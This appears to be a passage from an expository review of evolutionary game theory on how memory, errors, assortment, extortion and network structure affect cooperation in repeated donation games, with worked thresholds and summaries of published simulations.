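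Swapping L and τ leaves the formula unchanged. If L is infinite, memory has no effect and the threshold is τ. If τ is infinite, as in a very large well-mixed population, the threshold is L. The table compares thresholds for 50 agents with those for the very large population.

| Graph | τ | One-shot | Reactive-one | Memory-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 16 | 16 | 3.86 | 2.00 |
| k = 30 | −144 | never | 5.17 | 2.24 |
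| Complete graph (k = 49) | −49 | never | 5.55 | 2.30 |
| Very large, well-mixed | infinite | never | 5 | 2.21 |

As a check on the first reactive-one entry, substituting L = 5 and τ = 16 into the formula gives 81/21 = 3.86. As a graph gets denser, τ rises to infinity, then becomes a large negative number and moves toward zero. The thresholds with memory rise smoothly throughout.

Sun and colleagues simulated 50 agents on random graphs with k = 10 and k = 30, and the results agreed with these thresholds. They used both graphs where every agent has the same number of neighbors and scale-free graphs, where a few agents have many more neighbors than the rest.

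Memory also makes cooperation possible on the star, where the thresholds are 5 and 2.21. But if τ lies between −L and −1, the threshold is negative and cooperation cannot emerge even with memory. A complete graph has τ = −(N − 1), so a fully connected group needs at least seven members with reactive-one strategies and at least four with memory-one strategies. In very small groups, an agent gains too much in relative terms by harming the others.

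### Where the value of 5 comes from

The value of L for reactive-one strategies is simple enough to work out by hand. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak, in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, proved a general result for any number of strategies under weak selection. When new strategies appear only rarely, a strategy's success depends on the average of its pairwise contests with all the others. Strategy i has the advantage over strategy j if

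σ·a(ii) + a(ij) > a(ji) + σ·a(jj),

where a(ij) is what i earns against j, and σ = (τ + 1)/(τ − 1) measures the effect of the graph. In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, and the condition is the risk dominance of the previous section.

In the donation game, i's payoff against j is b times how often j cooperates minus c times how often i does. The advantage of i over j therefore has two parts:

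- σ(b − c) times the difference between how often i cooperates with its own kind and how often j does with its own
- minus (b + c) times how much more i cooperates with j than j cooperates with i

The next table gives both quantities for the eight reactive-one strategies in infinitely long games without errors. "Net giving" is how much more often a strategy cooperates than its opponent, averaged over all eight opponents.

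| Strategy | Cooperation with its own kind | Net giving |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC (two versions) | 1 | 1/2 |
| ALLD (two versions) | 0 | −1/2 |
| TFT, opening with C | 1 | 0 |
| TFT, opening with D | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite of TFT, opening with C | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Opposite of TFT, opening with D | 1/2 | −1/8 |

The population's cooperation rate rises if selection favors strategies that cooperate with their own kind more than half the time. Each strategy therefore gets a weight equal to its own rate minus one half. The weighted sum of the first column is 1.5, from the two versions of ALLC and the TFT that opens with C. The weighted sum of the second is 1, half of it from ALLC and half from ALLD. Cooperation emerges if

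1.5σ(b − c) > b + c.

With σ = 1, this means b > 5c, so L is 5. On the graph with ten neighbors, σ is 17/15 and the condition becomes 1.7(b − c) > b + c, or b/c > 3.86, as in the earlier table.

For memory-one strategies, L = 529/239 corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.65 instead of 1.5. In that larger set, strategies that cooperate with their own kind are less likely to give more than they receive.

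### What errors do

Errors remove the advantage of deterministic reactive-one strategies in infinitely long games. Sun and colleagues find that any chance of error raises L from 5 to infinity, so the threshold returns to the one-shot value τ.

The jump follows from the sums above. With errors, two TFT players cooperate half the time in the long run, whichever move they open with. Both versions of TFT then have a weight of zero, so only the contest between ALLC and ALLD affects the condition. The first sum falls from 1.5 to 1, while the second stays at 1. More frequent errors shrink both sums by the same factor. The condition is now σ(b − c) > b + c. No benefit is large enough when σ is 1, and on the graph with ten neighbors b/c must exceed 16. Baek and colleagues found the same pattern without a graph. Under weak selection, TFT neither gains nor loses, and ALLD is the most common strategy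 at any cost of cooperation.

The sudden jump depends on the games being infinitely long, because even a very rare error eventually disrupts such a game. At w = 0.9, with one action in a hundred going wrong, most games end before any error occurs. The same calculation then gives an L between 6 and 7, compared with 4.9 without errors. On the graph with ten neighbors, the threshold rises from about 3.8 to about 4.6, still far below 16.

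Deterministic memory-one strategies tolerate rare errors better, probably in part because they include WSLS, which returns to cooperation after a mistake. In a population of WSLS players, a constant defector averages b/2 per round by earning b every second round, while the others earn nearly b − c. WSLS can therefore resist defectors if b/c is above 2. Baek and colleagues found that, with rare errors and weak selection, WSLS was the most common of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules when b/c was above about 2.2.

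When errors become frequent, however, L turns negative for these strategies, and memory can make cooperation harder. If L were −50, for example, the threshold on the graph with ten neighbors would be 23.5 instead of 16. Reactive-one strategies do better than memory-one strategies here. For stochastic strategies of both kinds, L rises smoothly with the error rate.

### Longer games and longer memory

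The same calculation for shorter games without errors shows that reactive-one strategies quickly lose their advantage when partners seldom meet again. The thresholds are for 50 agents with ten neighbors each.

| w | Expected rounds | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 199 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | unlimited | 5 | 3.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few repetitions. Sun and colleagues found that for deterministic reactive-one strategies, L is lowest near w = 0.9 and then rises slightly. In all other sets, L kept falling as w increased. Memory-one strategies do better than reactive-one strategies when games are long and errors are rare, but worse when games are expected to be short.

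The effect of remembering more rounds also depends on w. In infinitely long games without errors, L falls as memory gets longer, whether strategies track only the partner's actions or both players'. For any given memory length, L is lower when strategies track both players' actions. In short games, there is little history to remember, and one round of memory can be better than two or three.

Press and Dyson had suggested that a longer memory gives no advantage against an opponent with a short one. Sun and colleagues argue that longer memory can still help cooperation spread through a population, even if it doesn't help a player win an individual match. In the simulations of *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), remembering more of the partner's actions raised cooperation when strategies could respond to the order of those actions, but not when they only counted the partner's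 defections.

### Why these thresholds cannot be compared with those for tit-for-tat alone

In the previous section, tit-for-tat players with ten neighbors needed a ratio of 1.24 at w = 0.9. The corresponding threshold here is about 3.8. The two thresholds were calculated for different populations and to answer different questions, so the gap does not mean that having more strategies to choose from makes agents worse at cooperating.

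The earlier figure assumes a very large population and a single reciprocator among defectors, whose chance of taking over must exceed 1/N. The new one assumes 50 agents who may try any of eight strategies, and their long-run cooperation rate must exceed one half. If the only strategies were ALLD and the TFT that opens with C, L would be 1 in infinitely long games without errors, and the threshold would be 1 on every graph.

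Adding one more strategy changes the result considerably. Tarnita and colleagues analyzed ALLC, ALLD and TFT together and found that, even with infinitely many rounds, selection in a well-mixed population works against ALLD only if b/c exceeds 3. Defectors gain nothing from TFT players in such a long game, but they can still exploit ALLC players.

The value of L can also depend heavily on strategies that few agents would sensibly use. Without the two versions of the opposite of TFT, the sums above give L = 2.6 instead of 5, and the threshold on the graph with ten neighbors falls from 3.86 to 2.29. Errors would then raise L only to about 5, not to infinity. Both the high reactive-one threshold and its complete collapse under errors therefore depend on agents trying the opposite of TFT as often as TFT itself. L is best read as a property of the whole strategy set, including how often agents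 try each strategy, rather than of memory alone.

### When selection is stronger and agents explore more

The formula is exact only in the limit of weak selection, but it can remain accurate under slightly stronger selection. In simulations of one-shot games on graphs of 100 agents, Allen and colleagues found that τ remained highly accurate when cooperating reduced an agent's fitness by 2.5 percent.

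Cooperation can persist at much lower benefit-to-cost ratios when selection is much stronger and exploration is frequent. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated large well-mixed populations playing infinitely long games with stochastic memory-one strategies. With 1,000 agents, strong selection and a 1 percent chance of exploring at each update, cooperation stayed high even when its cost was 99.7 percent of the benefit. This is a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 1.003, while the weak-selection formula for deterministic memory-one strategies gives a threshold of 2.21.

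Exploration helps partly by shortening the wait for strategies like TFT, which a population of defectors needs to escape defection. In large populations, exploration also maintains a mix of cooperative strategies, which slows the drift toward ALLC that lets defectors return. But in a population of 100, more exploration shortened the cooperative periods. New strategies in these simulations tended to have cooperation probabilities near 0 or 1, and cooperation was much less successful without this bias.

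Sun and colleagues found that deterministic strategies generally support cooperation better than stochastic ones, but in Nowak's simulations deterministic memory-one strategies did poorly in most games. Sun and colleagues studied weak selection and very rare exploration, so their finding may not apply to agents who experiment often and respond strongly to payoffs.

Frequent exploration also weakens the effect of the graph, because it breaks up clusters of similar agents. Tarnita and colleagues showed that enough exploration eliminates the effect of population structure in a model where agents interact within groups, and they conjectured that the same holds for many other structures.

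The formula assumes that partners act simultaneously, but the timing of moves may matter too. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, found that taking turns generally reduces cooperation when players' actions also change the benefits available later.

### One rule for every neighbor, spread by copying

Agents in the model apply one rule to all their neighbors, whereas a learner that recognizes its partners could play tit-for-tat with one and always defect against another.

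The formula also applies only if agents copy their neighbors. The meeting times used to calculate τ come from tracing who copied whom, and L is based on the assumption that strategies compete to spread, so we can't use either number to predict when a reward learner will cooperate.

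## What population structure still adds once strategies are conditional

For tit-for-tat players with ten neighbors and ten expected rounds, removing the graph raised the threshold by less than 0.1, so the graph made little difference. Population structure matters more once the defectors are gone and ALLC players, whom this comparison leaves out, can become common.

### How cooperation unravels

Among TFT players, an ALLC player earns the same b − c per round as everyone else. ALLC is therefore a neutral mutant, one that selection neither helps nor hinders, and its share of the population drifts by chance.

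If a defector appears when a fraction x of the population plays TFT and the rest play ALLC, it gains b from an ALLC player in every round but only once from a TFT player, so it averages b(1 − wx) per round. The others earn b − c per round, so the defector does better than they do if x is below c/(bw). In the example game (b = 3, c = 1) with w = 0.75, or four expected rounds, defectors can spread once ALLC players make up more than 56 percent of the population.

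This two-step route is called an indirect invasion. Defectors cannot invade TFT directly, but they can once a neutral mutant has spread. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar route out of defection. A suspicious version of TFT, which defects first and then copies its partner, is neutral among constant defectors because its partners never cooperate, so it always defects too. A more forgiving version, which cooperates twice before it starts copying, loses c in the first round with a suspicious partner, but both cooperate from the second round on. In the example game at w = 0.75, the forgiving version can spread once the suspicious version makes up about 26 percent of the population.

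More complex strategies do not remove the problem. García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that if games are long enough, every equilibrium has an indirect route out. (An equilibrium here is a strategy that no single agent can improve on while everyone else uses it.) Their proof places no limit on how much agents remember. Lindgren's 1991 simulations, in which memory could extend to five rounds and agents sometimes made mistakes, also went through cycles of cooperation and collapse.

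### Cooperation with an unlimited set of strategies

The set of allowed strategies determines which neutral mutants can appear. Sun and colleagues allowed 8 or 32 deterministic strategies. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) allows every strategy that a finite-state automaton can play. Such an automaton is a list of states. Each state specifies an action, the state that follows if the partner cooperates, and the state that follows if the partner defects. ALLC needs one state and TFT needs two. A larger automaton could forgive two defections but not a third.

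*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains how to simulate evolution in this open-ended set. At the start, every agent always defects. In each generation, agents play in random pairs, and the next generation is drawn with probabilities proportional to payoff. About one agent in 10,000 mutates by adding or deleting a state, changing a state's action or redirecting a transition. Repeated mutations can turn any automaton into any other. The payoffs are those of the example game with 1 added to each, and w is 0.75. In populations of 512 and 1,024, the average payoff swung repeatedly between the levels of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

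Van Veelen and colleagues found the same endless oscillation in populations without structure, where defection was substantially more common than cooperation. When they combined repetition with a small amount of assortment, conditional strategies sustained high levels of cooperation.

### What a little assortment changes

A single number, r, can represent assortment. With probability r an agent meets another agent with the same strategy, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The pair-approximation formula in the first section has this form, with r = 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of neighbors each agent has. If everyone has six neighbors, r is 0.2.

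A rare defector now meets another defector with probability r and gains nothing from it. Its average payoff falls to (1 − r)b(1 − wx), which makes it harder for defectors to exploit a population that has drifted toward ALLC. Assortment also helps cooperation return. A rare TFT player among defectors meets another TFT player with probability r, and TFT can spread if

r(b − c)/(1 − w) > (1 − r)c.

The table shows both effects in the example game at w = 0.75.

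| r | Neighbors on a similar graph | ALLC share above which defectors can spread | Can rare TFT players spread among defectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | well-mixed | 56% | no |
| 0.05 | 21 | 60% | no |
| 0.125 | 9 | 68% | yes |
| 0.2 | 6 | 78% | yes |
| 1/3 | 4 | never | yes |

Once assortment r reaches c/b, defectors cannot spread even if everyone else plays ALLC. This is Hamilton's rule, the condition under which natural selection favors helping relatives. With less assortment, defectors can still invade after ALLC replaces enough of the TFT players by drift, but ALLC has to reach a larger share first. In a population of 500, the chance that a single ALLC mutant drifts to this critical share falls from about 1 in 280 at r = 0 to about 1 in 390 at r = 0.2. The last column shows a larger change. Without assortment, a population of defectors returns to cooperation only after a lucky sequence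 of neutral mutants. Once r exceeds 1/9, selection favors TFT as soon as it appears. A little assortment may therefore raise cooperation more by shortening periods of defection than by preventing them.

The comparison with graphs is only approximate, because this calculation lets every agent compete with the whole population, not just its neighbors. For one-shot games, it gives a b/c threshold of k − 1, slightly lower than the death-birth threshold of k.

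More repetition is not always better. *Good and Evil*, a set of lecture slides on this work, maps outcomes by continuation probability and assortment. In one region full cooperation is the only stable outcome, while in another several outcomes are stable, all with some cooperation but not necessarily much. Reciprocity can create the second region because agents can use it to enforce partial cooperation.

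Suppose agents in a very long game alternate in step between cooperating and defecting, and never again help a partner who departs from the pattern. They average 1 per round in the example game. A newcomer that always cooperates with its own kind earns 2 per round with them, but at most about 0 with the alternating agents. It can spread only if r is above one half, whereas unconditional cooperators in a one-shot game would spread once r exceeded one third. According to a Max Planck Society press release, *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), this is why too much repetition can harm cooperation when assortment is already high. The release quotes García's recipe for human cooperation as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition".

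Tarnita and colleagues found a similar dependence under weak selection in a model with only ALLC, ALLD and TFT. Agents belong to sets, such as islands or institutions, play only within their own set and occasionally move to another. For some movement rates and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, selection worked against ALLD only with both enough rounds and enough sets. If agents moved too rarely or too often, the population behaved as if it were well-mixed.

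Structure can be even more important when agents have less specific memory. In generalized reciprocity, an agent who has received help is more likely to help the next agent it meets, whoever that is. Rankin and Taborsky (2009) showed in *Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity* that this behavior cannot evolve in a well-mixed population but can evolve with assortment. These agents cannot direct their help toward those who helped them, so assortment has to make it more likely that help reaches other helpers.

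### Repetition alone in large populations

In Nowak's 2026 simulations, large well-mixed populations cooperated at ratios barely above 1, which seems to contradict the finding that repetition alone produces mostly defection. Much of the difference may come from how often agents explore.

With 1,000 agents, very strong selection and a high cost of cooperation, Nowak's populations spent nearly all their time cooperating when between 0.5 and 5 percent of agents explored at each update. When fewer than one in 10,000 explored, they spent more time defecting than cooperating. The automaton simulations described above had a rate close to one in 10,000, with about one mutant every ten generations in a population of 1,024, whereas Nowak's most successful populations produced ten or more at each update. At similar exploration rates, the two sets of simulations broadly agree.

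*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) cites experiments in which people explore far too often to justify assuming that exploration is rare, as researchers often do to make calculations faster and results easier to interpret. The high-exploration results may therefore be more relevant for large groups of people.

Nowak's results refute the general claim that repetition needs population structure to produce high cooperation, but they do not show that any cooperative strategy is stable. Cooperation in these populations still typically ended through drift toward ALLC, as in an indirect invasion. Nowak's agents also remembered at most two rounds, so it is unclear whether frequent exploration would work as well with an open-ended set of strategies.

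Population size also matters. Nowak's populations of 100 agents often failed to sustain cooperation in demanding donation games. Structure may therefore still be useful in small populations, although it can also reduce the effective population size.

### When dividing a population hurts

Murase and colleagues found that splitting a population into equal groups raised cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was small but lowered it when the benefit was large, compared with a well-mixed population of the same total size. In their model, each agent plays an infinitely long donation game with every other member of its group, using one of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules, and occasionally makes mistakes. Agents usually copy the rules of members of their own group, sometimes copy those of outsiders, and rarely try a new one.

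Agents in small groups benefit from outdoing their co-players. Murase and colleagues call a strategy a rival if it never earns less than its co-player. ALLD, TFT and Grim are rivals. A partner strategy is instead designed for full cooperation, even though a defector may earn more than it does. WSLS is a partner strategy if b/c is at least 2.

Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, and compare WSLS with ALLD in a single isolated group. Two WSLS players earn 4 each per round. When WSLS meets ALLD, it loses 0.5 per round on average while the defector gains 2.5, a gap of 3. In a group of N agents, a lone WSLS player is more likely to take over from defectors than a lone defector is to take over from WSLS players if

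4(N − 2) > 3N,

which means that the group must have more than eight members. In a group of two, the defector always has the advantage because all that matters is who earns more from their one game. In a larger group, WSLS players also earn from each other, and those earnings eventually outweigh what they lose to defectors.

Copying between groups has the opposite effect. An agent that compares itself with an outsider has never played against it, so neither can have gained by exploiting the other. If this kind of comparison dominates, the strategy that earns more with its own kind spreads. Groups can therefore help cooperation spread once a cooperative group exists, but they can also make it harder for the first one to form. When the benefit of cooperation is large, a large well-mixed population already tends to cooperate, so dividing it into groups helps less and may reduce cooperation overall.

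This does not contradict the findings of van Veelen and colleagues, because assortment alone makes agents more likely to meet their own kind, while dividing a population into groups also makes them compete mainly with the agents they play. A graph has both effects, which is why birth-death updating sometimes made it harder for tit-for-tat to resist defectors.

Groups may help cooperation more when they compete with each other. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) used models and a behavioral experiment and found that neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation, but that the two together can. In their models, strategies that most earlier work had ignored undermined cooperation based on repetition alone.

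### How a lattice contains the damage

Indirect invasion also happens on lattices, but it need not affect the whole population at once. In *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, Szabó, Antal and colleagues (2000) simulated ALLC, ALLD and TFT on rings, square lattices and cubic lattices. Selection was strong, because an agent compared itself with one random neighbor and copied it if that neighbor had earned more, however small the difference.

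Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns between 1 and 2 from an ALLC player, and all other payoffs are 0. The dilemma is milder than in the donation game because a cooperator who meets a defector earns no less than it would by defecting. The payoffs also leave out what TFT players lose in the first round.

Without TFT, defectors took over on all three lattices. With TFT in a large, randomly mixed starting population, defectors disappeared and TFT and ALLC players remained together. This result depended on clusters of TFT players. On a square lattice, a four-by-four block of them guarantees it. Even if defectors take the outer sites, each of the four players in the middle has two TFT neighbors and earns at least 2 from them, while a defector next to it earns less than 2, so the block survives and can then expand into sites held by defectors.

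The ALLC players could not have survived alone. TFT players removed the defectors around them, so the ALLC players did not need to retaliate. However, defectors could not reappear in this version once they had died out, so the result does not show that the surviving mixture could resist new ones.

In a second, more severe test of the mixture, an agent becomes an ALLC player with probability p at each update, whatever its neighbors earn. Szabó and colleagues present this as an outside authority forcing some agents to cooperate. The rule also resembles the drift toward ALLC, except that it is faster and works in only one direction.

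If partners are random, TFT dies out under this pressure for any p between 0 and one half, and defectors make up (1 − 2p)/(1 − p) of the population. With p = 0.04, that is about 96 percent.

On a square lattice with the same p, all three strategies coexist. ALLC players appear inside TFT territory, defectors invade the areas where ALLC has become common, and TFT players invade the defectors from behind. The same steps destroy cooperation in a well-mixed population, but on the lattice they happen in different places at different times, so while defectors spread in one area, TFT players elsewhere can still replace them. The typical size of a TFT area is proportional to 1/p, so less pressure toward ALLC leaves larger areas of reciprocators and fewer defectors.

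The coexistence held only for small p. When a defector's payoff from an ALLC player was below 1.5, TFT died out once p exceeded about 0.11, and defectors died out only when p exceeded about 0.30. Between these values, only ALLC and ALLD players remained. When the payoff was above 1.5, TFT lasted until p reached about 0.13. Forcing a small fraction of agents to cooperate unconditionally reduced overall cooperation because each new ALLC player weakened the protection TFT provided.

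The shape of the network also matters. In simulations on a ring, TFT died out at every positive p. Szabó and colleagues estimated how fast the borders between strategies move when p is small. Defectors advance into ALLC territory at (1 − 3p)/2 sites per time step, and TFT players advance into defector territory at (1 − 11p)/2. With p = 0.01, these speeds are about 0.49 and 0.45, so a band of defectors with ALLC players ahead and TFT players behind can stay ahead of the TFT players. TFT players can eliminate the band only by closing in from both sides.

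*Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues, 2013) also reports that cooperation dominated spatial populations in simulations with one-round memory, even in severe prisoner's dilemmas.

### Extortion and cooperation between unlike neighbors

Conditional strategies can also protect cooperators without rewarding them generously. An extortion strategy adjusts its responses so that its own gain is always a fixed multiple, χ, of its partner's gain. In the example game with χ = 1.5, the agent named in each row earns:

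| | against an extortioner | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 2.18 | 0 |
| ALLC | 1.45 | 2 | −1 |
| ALLD | 0 | 3 | 0 |

An ALLC player earns less than the extortioner exploiting it, but more than it could earn from the same partner by defecting.

Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, placed these three strategies on square lattices and scale-free networks and let agents revise their strategies by myopic best response. Under this rule, an agent compares its current strategy with a randomly chosen alternative and usually switches only if the alternative would earn more against its current neighbors. Unlike an imitator, it can adopt a strategy that none of its neighbors uses.

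With only ALLC and ALLD on the square lattice, cooperators died out unless b/c was above about 12. Defecting always saves c per neighbor, so unconditional cooperation can persist under this rule only if the cost is so small that agents barely respond to it. When extortion was also available, cooperators survived even at b/c = 2, as long as χ was not too large.

On a square lattice in the example game, an agent does best by always cooperating if at least two of its four neighbors are extortioners. In a population of defectors, an extortioner earns 0, just as the defectors do, so extortioners can appear and form small clusters by chance. Cooperation then becomes worthwhile near those clusters, an effect Szolnoki and Perc compare to a Trojan horse that lets cooperators into defector territory.

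Clusters of extortioners matter here, but if defection is unavailable, cooperation survives because neighbors use different strategies, the opposite of the usual assortment of cooperators into clusters. The lattice settles into a checkerboard of cooperators and extortioners, in which each player's four neighbors all use the other strategy. Each cooperator earns about 5.8 in total and each extortioner about 8.7, and neither would gain by switching.

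If defection is available, an extortioner in the checkerboard can raise its payoff from 8.7 to 12 by defecting, so the pattern breaks up. The cooperators around a defector eventually change strategy too, and the area can fall into mutual defection until extortioners reappear by chance. As these local cycles continue, all three strategies persist in the wider population.

The outcome depends on how agents revise their strategies. When agents copied their neighbors instead, extortioners died out wherever cooperators could survive, and where cooperators could not survive, mostly defectors remained. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) similarly found that extortion can help cooperation get started in a well-mixed population but does not last. The checkerboard cannot persist when agents imitate their neighbors, because its cooperators would copy the neighbors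 who are exploiting them.

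## One action for all neighbors or one for each

In most of the models so far, reciprocators keep a separate record for each neighbor, so they can refuse to help one defector and go on helping everyone else. Many agents cannot single out a neighbor in this way. A shop that cuts its prices to punish one competitor also hurts nearby shops that did nothing wrong. Some experiments with people on networks also make each participant choose one action for all neighbors.

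Economists have studied this restriction in repeated games on networks, using models without copying. They ask whether an agent that knows the others' strategies could earn more by changing its own.

### Separate actions

If every agent plays Grim separately with each neighbor, cooperation is the better choice when w > c/b, the same condition as in a well-mixed population. The number of neighbors, k, does not appear in the condition because each edge is a separate two-player game, unaffected by what an agent does on other edges. In the example game (b = 3, c = 1), Grim sustains cooperation on every edge if w is above one third.

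The threat behind Grim is also credible. Once a partner is going to defect forever, an agent loses nothing by defecting too, and it saves c in every round.

Nava (2015), in *Repeated Games and Networks*, calls games in which agents choose a separate action for each neighbor separable, and treats the question of whether patient players can cooperate in them as trivial. The graph matters only if agents link their relationships. In a model by Ali and Miller that Nava describes, an agent that suffers a defection stops cooperating with all its partners, even though it could single out the defector. The faster news of the defection spreads, the more the defector loses, and for a given number of neighbors, fully connected groups can sustain the most cooperation.

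### A shared action, worked on a tree

Now suppose each agent must choose one action per round for all its neighbors and sees only what those neighbors do. Each agent cooperates until it sees any defection, then defects forever. The graph is a large tree, meaning it has no loops, and w is the chance that the whole network plays another round.

Deterring the first defection is no harder than before. A defector earns b once from each of its k neighbors, instead of b − c from each in every round, so cooperating is better if w > c/b.

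The difficulty is getting the neighbors to punish. Consider an agent with one neighbor that has just defected and will keep doing so. The other k − 1 neighbors have seen nothing and are still cooperating. If the agent punishes, it earns (k − 1)b in this round and nothing afterwards, because its innocent neighbors respond by defecting forever. If it ignores the defection, it earns (k − 1)b − kc in every round. It prefers to ignore the defection if

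[(k − 1)b − kc]/(1 − w) > (k − 1)b,

which simplifies to w > [k/(k − 1)](c/b).

With four neighbors in the example game, this limit is 4/9, or about 0.44. The rule therefore works only if w is between 0.33 and 0.44, which means an average of 1.5 to 1.8 rounds. At w = 0.9, punishing earns 9 in total and carrying on earns 50, so the threat to punish is not credible. A defector that knows this can expect to earn 12 per round from its four neighbors instead of the 8 it would earn by cooperating.

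Punishment becomes more attractive as more neighbors defect, because the agent has fewer good relationships to protect. The table shows this for an agent with four neighbors.

| Defecting neighbors | Earnings per round from cooperating | One-time earnings from defecting | Defecting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | w is below 0.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | w is below 0.67 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | always |

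Having more neighbors has the opposite effect. With one defecting neighbor, the upper limit on w is 0.67 for an agent with two neighbors and 0.37 for an agent with ten.

These results depend heavily on the tree structure. In a fully connected group, everyone sees the first defection and will defect in the next round anyway, so a punisher has no cooperative relationships left to protect, and the threat to punish is credible at any w.

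The answer also differs between a large square lattice and a tree, even though k is 4 in both. Suppose an agent's eastern neighbor defects in round 1. That neighbor's other neighbors defect in round 2, which causes the agent's northern and southern neighbors to defect from round 3, whatever the agent does. If the agent cooperates in round 2, it gives up 4 and preserves only its western neighbor's help, which is worth at most 3. It therefore does better to punish, however large w is. The agent needs to know the layout of the network to work this out, but in many settings agents know only who their own neighbors are.

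### Making punishment worthwhile

Nava and Piccione (2013), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, derive a range for w in which Grim works with a shared action. For the donation game with one defecting neighbor, this range has the limits given above. They also show how more patient agents can use Grim, by adapting Ellison's idea for randomly matched players. The agents divide the rounds among several games and respond to a defection only within the game where it happened. At w = 0.9, for example, they could play eight games in rotation. Each game then continues with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, which is inside the range. With four neighbors, some number of games works for any w above 0.75.

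This solution is fragile because all agents must divide the rounds in the same way and value the future equally. A single mistake also permanently ends cooperation in one of the games for everyone connected to the agent who made it.

Shorter punishments avoid some of these problems. Nava and Piccione (2014), in *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring*, propose a rule in which the victim of a defection defects for two rounds while the original defector goes back to cooperating. In the example game, a defector gains 1 from each neighbor in the first round and then loses 3 in each of the next two, compared with mutual cooperation. The victim's innocent neighbors punish the victim in turn. The victim cannot avoid this by delaying, because it must still defect for two rounds whenever it starts, so a sufficiently patient agent has little to gain from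 delay. Nava and Piccione use two rounds because agents could sometimes profit from postponing a one-round punishment.

On a graph without loops, the punishments travel outward and die out, and everyone is cooperating again within 3n rounds, where n is the number of agents. If the graph has loops, the punishments can travel around one and come back. Nava and Piccione show that their rule can still sustain cooperation if agents are patient and give every possible network some chance of being the real one. In the proof, each agent believes that a neighbor who defects has no other neighbors, so it never expects the punishments to return. This belief is consistent with what the agent has seen, but it can be wrong, and the result does not guarantee that cooperation will resume after a mistake.

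A stronger result holds for agents that care only about their long-run average payoff. These agents can repay each defection with exactly one defection. Suppose five agents on a ring are cooperating and agent 1 defects in round 1. Agents 2 and 5 retaliate in round 2, which also harms agents 3 and 4. Agents 3 and 4 retaliate in round 3 and, being neighbors, also harm each other. Those two harms cancel out, so everyone cooperates from round 4 on, after each agent has defected once. Nava and Piccione prove that cooperation resumes in this way on any graph after any finite series of mistakes.

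The rule needs unlimited patience because the number of defections an agent has yet to answer can grow without limit. If the agent at the center of a star has ignored a hundred defections by one neighbor, it still has to defect for a hundred rounds in return, which would disrupt its relationships with all its other neighbors.

Other work restores cooperation among agents with limited patience by restricting the graph or by helping the agents coordinate. Xue's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma with Local Interaction* restricts the network to a line. Cho's *Public randomization in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction* (2011) uses a random signal that everyone can see, and *Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction* lets agents communicate with their neighbors.

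Empty threats are less of a problem when agents can choose how much to cooperate. *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2012) studies agents who contribute to a public good and observe only some of the others. At the highest sustainable level of contribution, each agent is indifferent between contributing and defecting as long as everyone else contributes. After a defection, future contributions from others are less certain, so it is worthwhile to punish by no longer contributing. Grim strategies then support the most cooperation possible. On a fixed network, adding connections raises that maximum for everyone, because more agents find out about a defection sooner. The b/c > k rule implies the opposite, but connections in Wolitzky's model determine who observes whom, while everyone benefits from every contribution.

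Sometimes the best that agents can do is tolerate a defector. Nava describes a model by Haag and Lagunoff in which some agents are too impatient to cooperate. If a planner knows who they are, the best network has a core of patient cooperators who tolerate free riding by an impatient fringe.

### When one relationship affects another

Many agents can treat their neighbors separately but do so imperfectly. In the model of *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, an agent keeps a record for each partner. But with a probability called the crosstalk rate, it responds to its previous partner's behavior instead of its current partner's, perhaps because it confuses the two or is passing on the treatment it received. A learner that cannot tell its partners apart has a similar but more extreme problem.

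Ordinary mistakes affect only the game in which they happen, but crosstalk can carry a defection through the whole network. Alice may defect against Bob after a defector exploits her. Bob then has a reason to defect against Alice, and he may also defect against Charlie. If everyone else plays TFT, one constant defector eventually turns them all into defectors, at any positive crosstalk rate and on every network in the study.

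Forgiveness can stop defection from spreading. The simulations used generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives a defection one third of the time. With 16 agents and the example payoffs, generous players earned more than a lone defector up to a crosstalk rate of 0.85 on a ring, but only up to 0.41 on a complete graph. The limits for a square lattice and a graph with six neighbors per agent fell in between.

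According to the model's equations, generous players at the limit on the complete graph still help each other about 95 percent of the time. But they also help the defector about 58 percent of the time, up from 33 percent without crosstalk, because they often respond to it as if it were one of their cooperative partners. Generous players and the defector then both earn about 1.73 per game.

Sparse networks do better largely because crosstalk is harmless when the previous partner and the current one are the same, which happens half the time on a ring and one time in 15 on the complete graph. Excluding those cases, the two networks tolerate similar amounts of crosstalk. Agents can respond to the wrong partner about 43 percent of the time on the ring and 38 percent on the complete graph before the defector does better.

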